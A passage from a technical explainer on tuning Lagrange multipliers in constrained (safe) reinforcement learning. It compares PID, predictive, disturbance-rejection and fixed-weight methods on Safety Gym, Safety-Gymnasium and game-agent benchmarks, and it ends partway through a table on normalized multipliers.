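Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks when they used the standard multiplier update. They explained this by treating training as a feedback system, like a thermostat that adjusts a heater to hold a room at a set temperature. In constrained training, the adjustable input is λ, the measured quantity is the cost, and the target is the budget.

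As long as λ stays above zero, applying the standard update k times gives

λ_k = λ₀ + K_I × (sum of J_C − d over all k iterations)

where K_I is the multiplier's step size, written α in the two-answer problem. Engineers call this integral control, because the output is a running total of past errors. Its great merit is that it can come to rest only when the error is zero. Its drawback is that it responds late.

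If the cost oscillates around the budget as a sine wave, J_C − d = a sin(ωt), then integrating gives λ = λ* − (K_I a/ω) cos(ωt), which lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. λ therefore peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the budget, as in the two-answer problem. In that problem, with both step sizes at 0.1, the penalty peaks about 16 updates after the harm does. Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle lag in their plots of a Doggo run and recognized it as a sign of a badly tuned integral controller.

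The running total also makes λ overshoot at the start of training, when the policy is far over budget. Suppose the budget is 25, the robot's cost is 100 and K_I is 0.01. Each iteration then adds 0.75 to λ. If the policy needs ten more iterations to respond after λ reaches the right value, λ ends up 7.5 too high. It falls only when the cost is below the budget. Since the cost cannot be negative, it can be at most 25 below, so λ can fall by at most 0.25 per iteration. Removing the excess therefore takes at least 30 iterations, during which the robot is more cautious than its budget requires and earns less reward. Tighter budgets make this worse. With a budget of 5, the overshoot from the same ten iterations would take at least 190 iterations to remove.

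*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses this problem by replacing the running total with a weighted average of recent errors, so that old violations fade. But this average returns to zero when the error does, so λ stays positive only if the cost stays somewhat over budget, much as it does when the designer makes the multiplier decay.

### The PID update line by line

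Stooke and colleagues keep the running total and add two terms that respond sooner. The result is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in industrial engineering. The algorithm is short:

1. Choose three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. Set the running total I and the previous cost J_prev to zero.
2. At each iteration, estimate the current cost J_C from the latest episodes.
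3. Compute the error, Δ = J_C − d.
4. Compute the increase in cost, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev).
5. Update the running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
6. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
7. Store J_C as J_prev, and update the policy using the new λ.

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the standard update. The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term, K_D ∂, responds to rising cost, even under budget. Line 4 ignores decreases, so this term never rewards the policy for reducing cost.

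In an invented run, the budget is 25, the previous cost is 25, and the controller gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1.

| Cost | Proportional term | Integral term | Derivative term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 65 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 45 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 15 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The integral term alone would still be at its maximum when the cost returned to its budget of 25. The full multiplier peaks at the same time as the cost and has lost most of its peak value by the time the cost is back to 25.

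The integral term is still necessary. With the proportional term alone, λ would be zero whenever the cost was at its limit, and the policy would start to exceed the limit again. The cost would settle λ*/K_P above the limit, just enough to keep λ at λ*.

### Friction without curvature

In the two-answer problem, with p the probability of a harmful answer and m the curvature of the reward, a proportional gain of β changes the multiplier's equation to

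λ̇ = α(p − 0.2) + βṗ

The policy's equation is still ṗ = η(1 − mp − λ). Differentiating it and substituting for λ̇ gives

p̈ + η(m + β)ṗ + ηα(p − 0.2) = 0

The proportional term therefore adds β to the friction coefficient m. The damping ratio rises to ((m + β)/2)√(η/α), and the resting point is unchanged because βṗ is zero when p is at rest. p now settles even with m = 0, where the ordinary update oscillates forever. At equal step sizes, a β of 2 is enough to remove the oscillation.

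In the earlier example with m = 0.5 and η = 0.1, slowing the multiplier to α = 0.00625 raised the damping ratio to 1 but led to a net overspend of 144. Keeping α at 0.1 and adding β = 1.5 gives the same damping ratio with a net overspend of only 9, if p starts at the budget and λ at 0. The proportional term adds nothing to λ once p is back on budget, so the integral term must supply all of λ*, and with the larger α it reaches λ* with less overspend.

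For policies with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to Platt and Barr's damping matrix, where g is the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds its limit and ∇g is the gradient of g. This addition can never reduce the damping, but it acts only along ∇g, the direction in which the cost changes fastest, so it does not damp policy changes that leave the cost the same.

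An augmented Lagrangian, which Hestenes and Powell each proposed in 1969, gets its friction from the quadratic penalty that Platt and Barr also used. For the two-answer problem it is

L(p, λ) − (c/2)(p − 0.2)²

and its slope in p contains the extra term −c(p − 0.2). The policy therefore responds as if the multiplier were λ + c(p − 0.2), which is exactly what a proportional gain of β = c produces.

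With matching starting values, the proportional method and the quadratic penalty follow the same path in continuous time. Stooke and colleagues argue that the proportional method is better in general, because the quadratic penalty adds a term, cg∇²g, to the damping matrix that can reduce damping. This comparison is misleading because λ in the proportional method already includes βg, so the term λ∇²g in Platt and Barr's matrix contains βg∇²g as well. In practice the two methods differ in timing. The PID controller sets λ once per iteration and holds it for several policy steps, whereas a quadratic penalty can change at every step as the estimated cost changes. The PID version is also easier to add to existing code, because it doesn't change the policy's objective.

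The derivative term, by contrast, can limit overshoot without providing lasting damping. In the two-answer problem, a derivative gain of γ slows every increase in p by a factor of 1 + ηγ and leaves decreases as fast as before. With η = 0.1 and γ = 30, p rises at a quarter of its former speed. If p starts on budget with λ too low and there is no curvature, the first peak is half as high as it would be without the derivative term, but the later swings don't shrink.

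### What the controllers did in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues first tested the proportional term on DoggoButton1, with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, both cost and return oscillated. Setting K_P to 1 damped the oscillation at all four limits, and returns stayed good. These limits are two to eight times the limit of 25 at which PPO-Lagrangian had earned no return with Doggo, so the robot could incur far more cost while learning to walk.

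The experiments on DoggoGoal2 used a budget of 50 and varied K_I over several orders of magnitude for K_P values of 0, 0.25 and 1. With K_P at 0, a K_I large enough to remove the oscillation also lowered the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for any K_I below 0.1. A designer could therefore choose any K_I between these two limits, which differ by a factor of about a thousand.

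Stooke and colleagues compared whole runs by adding up the amount by which cost exceeded the budget at each iteration, counting iterations under budget as zero. Unlike with average cost, iterations under budget do not offset those over it. Over 1,000 iterations with a budget of 25, a run whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 would score 12,500, and a run that stays at 25 would score zero. On DoggoGoal2, proportional control reached combinations of high return and low cumulative violation that the standard update did not reach at any setting. It also reduced cumulative violation on PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1 when K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. Each data point was an average of four runs.

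Stooke and colleagues showed why a fast integral term lowers the return by plotting λ/(1 + λ), the share of the policy update that goes to reducing cost, on DoggoButton1. With K_I = 0.1, this share jumped between 0 and 1, so the policy learned almost entirely from reward at some iterations and almost entirely from cost at others. The cost stayed near the budget, but the robot kept losing opportunities to improve at its task. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the share was fairly steady, so the policy could learn from reward at every iteration. Some of this steadiness may come from averaging the inputs to the proportional and derivative terms over many iterations, which Stooke and colleagues did to reduce noise.

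Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1, with and without the proportional term. It also slowed the rise in cost while the robot was still under the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made cost climb more gradually to the new limit. But their analysis of the many-parameter case shows that the term also weakens the existing damping and may cause instability.

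### Keeping the size of the update steady

A large multiplier causes trouble even if it doesn't oscillate. The policy's gradient is ∇J_R − λ∇J_C, so at λ = 99 the cost part is 99 times its normal length, and a single update can wreck the policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ:

(J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ. It makes the gradient a weighted average, with weight 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on cost, so the update is never larger than the larger of the two gradients. At λ = 99, the weights are 0.01 and 0.99. A multiplier that grows without bound therefore no longer produces enormous updates, but the policy almost stops learning from reward.

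With plain gradient steps, the rescaling also reduces damping because it slows the policy relative to the multiplier. Near the solution, the policy's effective step size is η/(1 + λ*). In the two-answer problem with m = 0.5 and equal step sizes, λ* is 0.9 and the damping ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.18. A proportional term can restore the lost damping.

Controllers are also sensitive to the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same but λ* becomes ten times larger, so gains that worked before are ten times too weak. On PointGoal1, Stooke and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. With fixed gains the three runs behaved very differently, and at a factor of 10 λ had still not reached its final value when training ended. They then multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖, so that the reward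 and cost terms have equally large gradients at λ = 1. The three runs became nearly identical. With this scaling, λ = 1 is a natural starting value, but λ no longer measures how much reward an extra unit of cost budget would add, because the ratio changes during training.

### Choosing the multiplier by looking ahead

Once a controller sets λ, designers can replace PID with other methods from control engineering. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) points out that all of these methods assume raising λ will lower the cost. This assumption may fail for many updates if the policy responds slowly or is stuck where it can't reduce its cost, and any controller will then keep raising the penalty to little effect.

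A PID controller uses only past and present costs. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use predicted costs as well. At each iteration, their algorithm simulates the next 20 policy updates and searches for the 20 multipliers that minimize the sum of

J_C² + Rλ²

along the way, where R is a small weight (0.0001) that discourages large multipliers. It applies the first multiplier to the real policy, discards the other 19 and repeats the search at the next iteration. Engineers call this procedure model predictive control.

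The tests used two classic control problems, steering a point mass along a line and balancing a pole on a cart without letting the cart leave its track. Zhang and colleagues measured the safe region, the share of starting positions from which the system stayed within its limits, to a tolerance of 0.1, for 200 steps. The safe region was up to 7.2 percent larger than with a PID controller, and average reward was about the same.

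Both problems have simple, known equations of motion, which makes it practical to simulate 20 updates. In Safety Gym, an algorithm would have to estimate from noisy data how each simulated update changes the cost. The paper's optimality proof is also narrower than it seems, because it assumes that expected cost is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The total cost in this problem cannot be negative and the budget is zero, so under that assumption at most one setting of the policy's parameters could satisfy the constraint.

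### A budget that tightens gradually

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control. Its controller makes two changes to PID. The first replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the robot's current cost and falls smoothly to the real budget. For example, with an initial cost of 75 that is not yet changing, a budget of 25 and a tightening speed of 0.1 per iteration, the target is about 62 after 10 iterations, 45 after 20 and 27 after 50. The running total then counts only the gap between the cost and this target, so an unsafe starting policy no longer builds up a large surplus in λ.

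The second change is an observer, a formula that estimates from recent costs how everything other than λ is affecting the cost. The controller then sets λ to cancel that influence. After some algebra, the observer disappears into the three PID gains:

K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁, K_D = ω + k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are chosen by the designer and ω is the observer's speed. The algorithm sets ω during training from the way the measured cost changes. With a constant target and a constant ω, the update would be an ordinary PID controller, so the moving target and the automatic choice of ω are what is new.

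Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduced the share of training spent over budget by up to 74 percent, the size of violations by up to 89 percent, and average cost by up to 67 percent. The gains varied greatly between tasks. With a budget of 25, the share of training spent over budget was as follows:

| Training algorithm and task | Standard update | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
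| PPO, RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 54.9% | 44.8% | 29.1% |
| TD3, CarPush | 80.9% | 70.5% | 40.6% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

TRPO and TD3 are alternatives to PPO, and Racecar is another wheeled robot. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the spread across runs was about 20 percentage points for each method, nearly as large as the gap between PID and the new controller.

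An experiment that removed one part at a time supports the explanation based on accumulated violation. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the full method spent 33 percent of training over budget. That share rose to 65 percent without the moving target, 54 percent without the automatic ω, and 79 percent with plain PID. The method still needs tuning, though the paper presents it as a way to avoid that. Changing k₁ from 0.01 to 1 on the same task raised the share of training over budget from 20 to 70 percent.

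### A correction that depends on the slope of the cost

A proportional term with a fixed gain pushes the policy's parameters by K_P × g × ‖∇g‖, where g is the overspend. Where cost changes steeply with the parameters, the push is large, although a small step would be enough to get back within budget. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, reverse this relationship. To a first approximation, the shortest step back to the budget has length g/‖∇g‖. While the policy is over budget, their method therefore uses the multiplier

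λ + κg/‖∇g‖²

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the overspend to correct. The update rule for λ itself stays the same.

With a constraint violation of 10 and κ = 0.5, the method adds 5 to the multiplier where the gradient has length 1, and the extra push on the parameters has length 5. It adds only 0.05 where the gradient has length 10, and the extra push has length 0.5. A fixed gain of 0.5 would give pushes of length 5 and 50 in the two cases.

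The correction comes from a quadratic penalty that applies only when the policy exceeds the budget, so it damps oscillations only while the policy is unsafe. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the penalty leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged. The team measured how quickly a policy returned to safety, how much reward it kept while doing so and how often it broke the limit. On navigation and locomotion tasks, policies trained with this method recovered faster than those trained with earlier multiplier and penalty methods and earned higher returns within the constraint.

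### Diffusion policies

Most robot policies in these experiments choose actions from a bell curve around a single preferred action. A diffusion policy can represent several good actions at once, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. It starts with random noise and refines it into an action over many small steps. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, use the Lagrangian to guide those steps, so that the probability of an action is proportional to

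exp((Q_R − λ(Q_C − d))/T)

where Q_R and Q_C are the total reward and cost to expect after taking the action, and the temperature T controls how random the policy is.

Because λ is in the exponent, its oscillations have much larger effects. Suppose T is 1 and two actions have equal expected reward, but one has an expected cost 2 units higher. When λ rises from 1 to 3, the odds of choosing the higher-cost action fall by a factor of about 55, and they recover when λ returns to 1. Errors in the estimates of Q_R and Q_C also make the guidance irregular, especially early in training.

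Cheng and colleagues respond with an augmented Lagrangian. In the guidance for each action, they replace λ with

max(0, λ + ρ(Q_C − d))

where ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty. This is a proportional term again, but it responds to the expected cost of each individual action, whereas a PID controller responds to the average cost of the whole policy. The penalty adds curvature near the budget and makes the guidance smoother. In the experiments, the method earned returns comparable to those of earlier safe reinforcement learning methods with consistently fewer violations.

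Cheng and colleagues also state that, at the optimal multiplier, the augmented version leaves the policy's action probabilities unchanged. This follows from their formula only if every action's expected cost equals the budget. For other actions near the budget, the formula subtracts an extra (ρ/2)(Q_C − d)² from the score. This makes costly actions less likely, but it also makes actions well under budget less likely than under the ordinary Lagrangian. With λ = 3, ρ = 1 and T = 1, an action whose expected cost is 1 below the budget loses about 40 percent of its weight relative to an action exactly on budget.

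## Eight benchmark tasks that compare fixed and learned weights

Stooke and colleagues compared their controllers with another way of learning λ. A designer could instead train with many fixed values of λ and keep the one whose policy comes closest to the budget. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed and learned multipliers on four simulated robot tasks. The March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers eight tasks.

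The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite modelled on Safety Gym. Four use the Point robot: the three Safety Gym tasks (PointGoal1, PointButton1 and PointPush1) and one in which the robot circles inside boundaries (PointCircle1). In the other four, simulated bodies named Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant earn reward for moving forward as fast as possible, and each time step above a speed limit adds to the cost.

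For each task, the team trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They picked two budgets per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running. At each budget they ran the standard gradient update, a PID controller, and the fixed multiplier they had selected for that budget from the sweep. Every run lasted 35 million steps, and every setting had 10 random seeds, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs.

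### From fixed weights to a curve

Spoor and colleagues trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ and averaged each policy's return and cost over the last 5 percent of training. Plotting these averages gives a curve of the return a robot can achieve at each level of cost. To find λ* for a budget, they looked up the λ at which the smoothed cost equals the budget.

If R(c) is the best return at cost c, and the curve bends downward, the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed λ leads to the policy where the slope R′(c) equals λ. Differentiating gives

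dc/dλ = 1/R″(c)

A change in λ hardly affects the cost where the curve bends sharply, but even a tiny change shifts the cost a lot where the curve is nearly straight and R″ is close to zero. The two-answer problem behaved the same way when its curvature m was small.

On PointGoal1, the curve of return against cost bends near a cost of 25. The gradient update reached a return of 6.62 at a cost of 9.06 and 22.83 at a cost of 25.52, so each extra unit of cost added about 1 to the return. The PID controller reached a return of 24.73 at a cost of 30.84, a gain of only about 0.36 per extra unit of cost. If λ is the slope of this curve, any value between 0.36 and 1 would leave the cost near 25.

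On PointButton1, return rises roughly linearly with cost, by about 0.27 per unit of cost between the gradient update's results at the two budgets. A λ slightly above 0.27 makes the lowest cost on that line optimal, and a λ slightly below it makes the highest cost optimal. This is consistent with the fixed weight chosen for a budget of 25 ending at a cost of 14.11.

Hopper's curve rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, flattens until about 300 and then steepens again. No fixed weight can select a policy in the flat part. In the following comparison, the first two policies come from Spoor and colleagues. The third, PPO without a limit, comes from OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, which benchmarks the library's own implementations. The OmniSafe runs lasted only 10 million steps, so the numbers are approximate.

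| Hopper policy | Return | Cost | Return − cost (λ = 1) | Return − 1.5 × cost (λ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient update, budget 25 | 1,683 | 25 | 1,658 | 1,646 |
| PID, budget 400 | 1,713 | 347 | 1,366 | 1,192 |
| PPO without a limit | 2,337 | 550 | 1,787 | 1,512 |

The middle policy is never the best of the three. As λ falls from 1.5 to 1, the cost of the best policy jumps from 25 to 550, and a budget of 400 is between those values. Policies trained on Hopper with the fixed weight chosen for that budget had an average cost of 429, with a standard deviation of 199 across seeds.

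### Why these multipliers are not prices

In these experiments λ is not the slope itself, because Spoor and colleagues used Stooke and colleagues' gradient scaling. If r is the scaling ratio, ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖, the policy stops changing when

∇J_R = λr∇J_C

so the slope at that point is λr.

If the algorithm knows both gradients exactly, the scaling also means that the two sides of the equation can cancel only at λ = 1, because the left side has length ‖∇J_R‖ and the right side has length λ‖∇J_R‖. When λ is below 1, the reward term is larger and the policy keeps moving toward higher reward, while a λ above 1 keeps it moving toward lower cost. Stooke and colleagues intended something like this, since they wanted λ* to be close to 1 in every task. The scaling makes fixed weights look worse than they need to, because a fixed λ no longer holds the policy at one point on the curve.

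Real training is less extreme because noise lengthens both measured gradients and the algorithm averages r over recent updates. As a result, r does not follow the slope exactly, and intermediate policies can persist. Even so, the sensitivity to λ that Spoor and colleagues measured probably comes from the scaling as well as the tasks.

### Results at two budgets

The table gives average return and then average cost for four of the eight tasks.

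| Task | Budget | Fixed λ* | Gradient update | PID | Highest return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | Fixed |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 | PID |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 | Gradient |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 | None |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | Gradient |
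| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 | Fixed |

Across the 16 combinations of task and budget, the gradient update had the highest return within budget seven times, PID six times and the fixed weight twice. In the remaining combination, PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, all three methods exceeded the budget. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, either across tasks or across budgets for the same task.

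This count treats small and large violations alike. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, the fixed weight and the gradient update exceeded the budget by about 2 percent, which is hardly a safety failure. With a budget of 10, PID earned more than three times the return of the other methods, but its cost was 27.47, nearly three times the limit. Some wins are also very small. On PointCircle1 with a budget of 10, the fixed weight beat the gradient update by 1.0, while the standard deviations across seeds were 3.4 and 5.3.

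PointCircle1 also shows that missing the budget can reduce reward only slightly. The fixed weight chosen for a budget of 25 left about 20 units unused, but its reward was only 0.9 lower than that of PID, which used almost all of the budget.

### A winning average that may describe no single robot

HalfCheetah at a budget of 400 is one of the two tasks on which the fixed weight won. The average cost was 284, but the standard deviation across seeds was 428. Cost cannot be negative, so a standard deviation that large means a few runs had very high costs. The average return was 4,089, with a standard deviation of 1,972.

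All four numbers fit a split in which seven runs finished with a return of about 2,860 and a cost of about 18, and three finished with a return of about 6,950 and a cost of about 900. The first group resembles the fixed weight's result at a budget of 25. The second resembles PPO without a limit, which had a return of 6,922 and a cost of 919 in OmniSafe's benchmark. If this reading is right, no run came near the budget of 400, and a designer who deployed one of the ten robots at random would have a 30 percent chance of getting one that sped about 90 percent of the time.

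The split also explains why the fixed weight scored so well. On a straight line between the two groups, a cost of 315 corresponds to a return of about 4,240, while the gradient update averaged only 2,940 at that cost. Averaging the results of very cautious and very fast robots gives a better score than training robots that keep to the budget, much as a mixture of routes was best for the delivery robot. But the delivery robot switched routes between shifts, whereas each HalfCheetah policy stays either cautious or fast.

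The other running tasks show the same pattern. At a budget of 400, the standard deviation of the cost ranged from 199 to 428 across the four tasks with the fixed weight, and from 25 to 191 with the two learned multipliers. A learned multiplier can correct a run that drifts above or below the budget because its updates depend on that run's cost, whereas a fixed weight stays the same for every seed, whatever the cost.

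### How much the PID result depends on its gains

Spoor and colleagues tested a single PID setting, with K_P = K_I = 10⁻⁴ and K_D = 0. These gains are so low that the controller can hardly react during a run.

The algorithm updates λ every 20,000 time steps, or 1,750 times in 35 million steps. In OmniSafe's implementation, which the team used, the integral term starts at the initial λ, here 1, and grows by K_I times the excess cost at each update. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 10, the final excess of 17.47 adds 0.0017 per update, so raising λ by 1 takes about 570 updates. With a budget of 25, the final excess is 5.84, and the same increase takes about 1,710 updates, almost the whole run. This may be why the final costs differ by only 3.4 when the budgets differ by 15.

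The gradient update used a learning rate of 0.035, which is 350 times K_I, but the actual difference in speed depends on the optimizer, which users can choose in OmniSafe. SafePO, a sister library of OmniSafe, uses Adam, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient. While the excess stays fairly steady, Adam changes λ by about 0.035 per update however large the excess is, so raising λ by 1 takes about 29 updates.

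The proportional term had even less effect. At an excess of 17.47, it adds 0.0017 to a multiplier that started at 1. Stooke and colleagues had tested their gradient scaling on the Safety Gym version of PointGoal1, also with a budget of 25, using K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.001. With that K_P, the same excess would add 1.7. The study by Spoor and colleagues therefore shows that a slow controller can end far over budget, but it is a weak test of proportional control. In the revision, Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common one in practice and acknowledge that other gains would be more informative.

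OmniSafe's benchmark of the same two update rules produced different results. With the library's default settings and a cost budget of 25, PID finished PointGoal1 with a cost of 25.74 and a return of 8.43, while the gradient update finished with a cost of 25.80 and a return of 12.96. On all eight of the benchmark's navigation tasks, PID had a smaller spread in cost and a lower return than the gradient update. In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, PID had the higher return in six of eight navigation comparisons, often because it used more of the budget or exceeded it. Whether PID is more cautious or more permissive than the gradient update seems to depend more on its settings than on the rule itself.

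Results also depend on the underlying learning algorithm. In OmniSafe, combining PID with TRPO instead of PPO raised the return on PointGoal1 to 19.24 and lowered the cost to 21.38. Spoor and colleagues used PPO for their main results, but their preliminary tests with SAC produced curves of a different shape.

### What changed between the two versions

The 2025 version made a stronger claim for learned multipliers. At a budget of 25, the gradient update matched the best fixed weight on PointCircle1 and PointGoal1 and did better on PointButton1 and PointPush1. Spoor and colleagues attributed the advantage to the path training takes. This is plausible because they started λ at 0.001, so a robot could first learn its task with almost no penalty, and the penalty grew only once the robot was competent. A fixed weight penalizes contacts from the first step, when a robot that stands still may score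 better than one learning to move.

The revision's results support the claim less well. On PointPush1, the gradient update had a return of 4.38 and the fixed weight 4.96, and both were over budget. On PointButton1, the gradient update's return was 1.8 higher than the fixed weight's, but its cost was 12.6 higher. At that task's rate of about 0.27 of return per unit of cost, the additional cost would be expected to add about 3.4 to the return. The revision started λ at 1 and used layers of 512 units instead of 64, so it is hard to say whether the early advantage depended on the low starting value.

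In the first version, the team saw no clear Pareto front in the curves for any of its four tasks, but the revision bases its whole analysis on such fronts and recommends testing every algorithm at several budgets. That advice seems right whatever one thinks of the ranking. Testing only at a budget of 25 would have put PID ahead on three of the four navigation tasks, while testing only at a budget of 10 would have put the gradient update ahead on three of the four.

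The first version found that there is no good rule for guessing λ* in advance, and this still holds. λ* rose with task difficulty over the first three navigation tasks, then dropped for PointPush1, the hardest.

### The price of a tuned weight

The comparison gives the fixed weight the advantage of a sweep, which a practitioner would have to run. Each run took about 23 core-hours, so the sweep for one task, with 25 values and 10 seeds per value, took 5,750 core-hours, or 15 days on a 16-core computer. Ten runs with a learned multiplier take about 14 hours on the same machine.

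A designer with only one budget in mind could search with fewer training runs. Average cost fell as λ rose on all eight tasks, so the designer could train at a middle value, compare the average cost with the budget to rule out half of the range, and repeat. Five rounds would be enough for 25 values. With 10 seeds per round, this takes about three days, still five times as long as training with a learned multiplier, and the designer has to start again if the rewards change.

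The fixed weight also tracks the budget poorly. Across the 16 combinations, its average cost ranged from 2 to 127 percent of the budget, compared with 78 to 111 percent for the gradient update and 41 to 275 percent for the PID controller with its low gains. A learned multiplier that reacts fast enough therefore lets a designer control the cost without a search, which is its main advantage over a fixed weight.

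The sweep over fixed weights produces a curve of return against safety cost, so a designer can see how much return a budget would lose before choosing one. On PointCircle1, cutting the safety cost from about 23 to 5 loses only about 2 percent of the return, so a strict budget is an easy choice. On PointGoal1, cutting it from 25 to 10 loses about 70 percent. A single run with a learned multiplier gives only one point on the curve. A fixed weight also keeps the training objective constant, so the multiplier cannot oscillate or overshoot.

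Even when the average cost is close to the budget, many runs exceed it. On Hopper with a budget of 25, the gradient update's average cost was 24.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2 across seeds. If the costs follow a bell curve, nearly half of runs end over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than the one they need. Lowering Hopper's training budget to 19 would put about 85 percent of runs under 25, if the spread stayed the same. The loss in return would depend on how steep the curve is just below the budget, and on Hopper it is steep.

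## A game agent given a constraint it cannot meet

Training with a stricter budget than the designer needs works only if some policy can meet that budget. If none can, the cost stays over budget, so every update raises λ. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) created this situation on purpose in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

The research took place at Ubisoft La Forge, a video game company's research group. The agent is a game character that has to reach a green tile in a small map called the Arena. A designer can limit how often it stands in lava, jumps, looks away from a marker, breaks a speed limit or runs low on energy. Each behavior has a cost of 1 at every time step when it occurs and 0 otherwise, so a budget is the share of time the agent may spend on that behavior, such as 1 percent for standing in lava.

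In one experiment, Roy and colleagues required the agent never to touch the ground, which is impossible for a character that can only jump. After 7.5 million time steps, they replaced this constraint with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, λ kept rising and the agent's performance collapsed. The error of the critic, which predicts future reward and cost, also diverged.

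### Why the multiplier never stops rising

Suppose that every policy exceeds the budget by at least δ, where δ is positive. Each update then raises λ by at least αδ, and after n updates

λ_n ≥ λ₀ + nαδ

This bound doesn't depend on the reward or the learning algorithm, so improving them can't stop the growth. If the agent has to spend at least half its time on the ground and α is 0.03, λ rises by at least 0.015 per update. The Arena agents updated their multipliers every 2,000 time steps. At that rate, 7.5 million steps contain 3,750 updates, which raise λ by at least 56.

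The Lagrangian also has no saddle point. If R_max is the best reward any policy can earn when the constraint is ignored, the Lagrangian's maximum at a given λ is at most R_max − λδ. This bound falls indefinitely as λ rises, so no value of λ minimizes that maximum.

A growing λ doesn't necessarily ruin the policy. When the delivery robot's long route is closed and its budget is 1 near-collision, its best choice for any λ above 5 is the middle route, which is also the least harmful one left. If the robot found its best route exactly after every update, it would keep taking the middle route as λ grew forever.

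Roy and colleagues attribute the collapse to overly large policy updates, which a large λ can cause with a neural network. They trained separate critics for the reward and for each cost, and λ does not appear in any critic's training targets, so it can disrupt the critics only through the policy. The policy probably changes too fast for the critics to keep up, and then learns from their outdated predictions.

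### When the budget is only slow to reach

Roy and colleagues used the impossible constraint to simulate a feasible one that takes the agent a long time to learn. λ rises the same way under both until the agent learns to meet the feasible one. It then falls slowly, as it does after an overshoot. If cost exceeds the budget by 0.5 for 1,000 updates and then stays 0.1 below it, λ takes 5,000 updates to return to its starting value.

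A very large λ therefore doesn't prove that the budget is impossible. The bound based on slack limits only the optimal multiplier, and λ can rise far above it while the policy is still learning. A designer can learn more by training a second policy to minimize only cost. If that policy meets the budget, the budget is feasible. Otherwise, the budget may be impossible or the learning algorithm may be too weak to find a policy that meets it, and λ is likely to keep rising in either case.

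### Normalized multipliers

To keep the updates from growing, Roy and colleagues pass the multipliers through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. For K constraints, the weights are

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

λ₀ = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K)

Training adjusts the numbers z_k, a₀ is a reference value for the reward, and λ₀ is the reward's weight. The policy maximizes

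λ₀J_R − Σ λ_k(J_Ck − d_k)

The effective exchange rate between a cost and the reward is λ_k/λ₀ = exp(z_k − a₀). With a single constraint and a₀ = 0, the weights are:

| z | Weight on cost | Weight on reward | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
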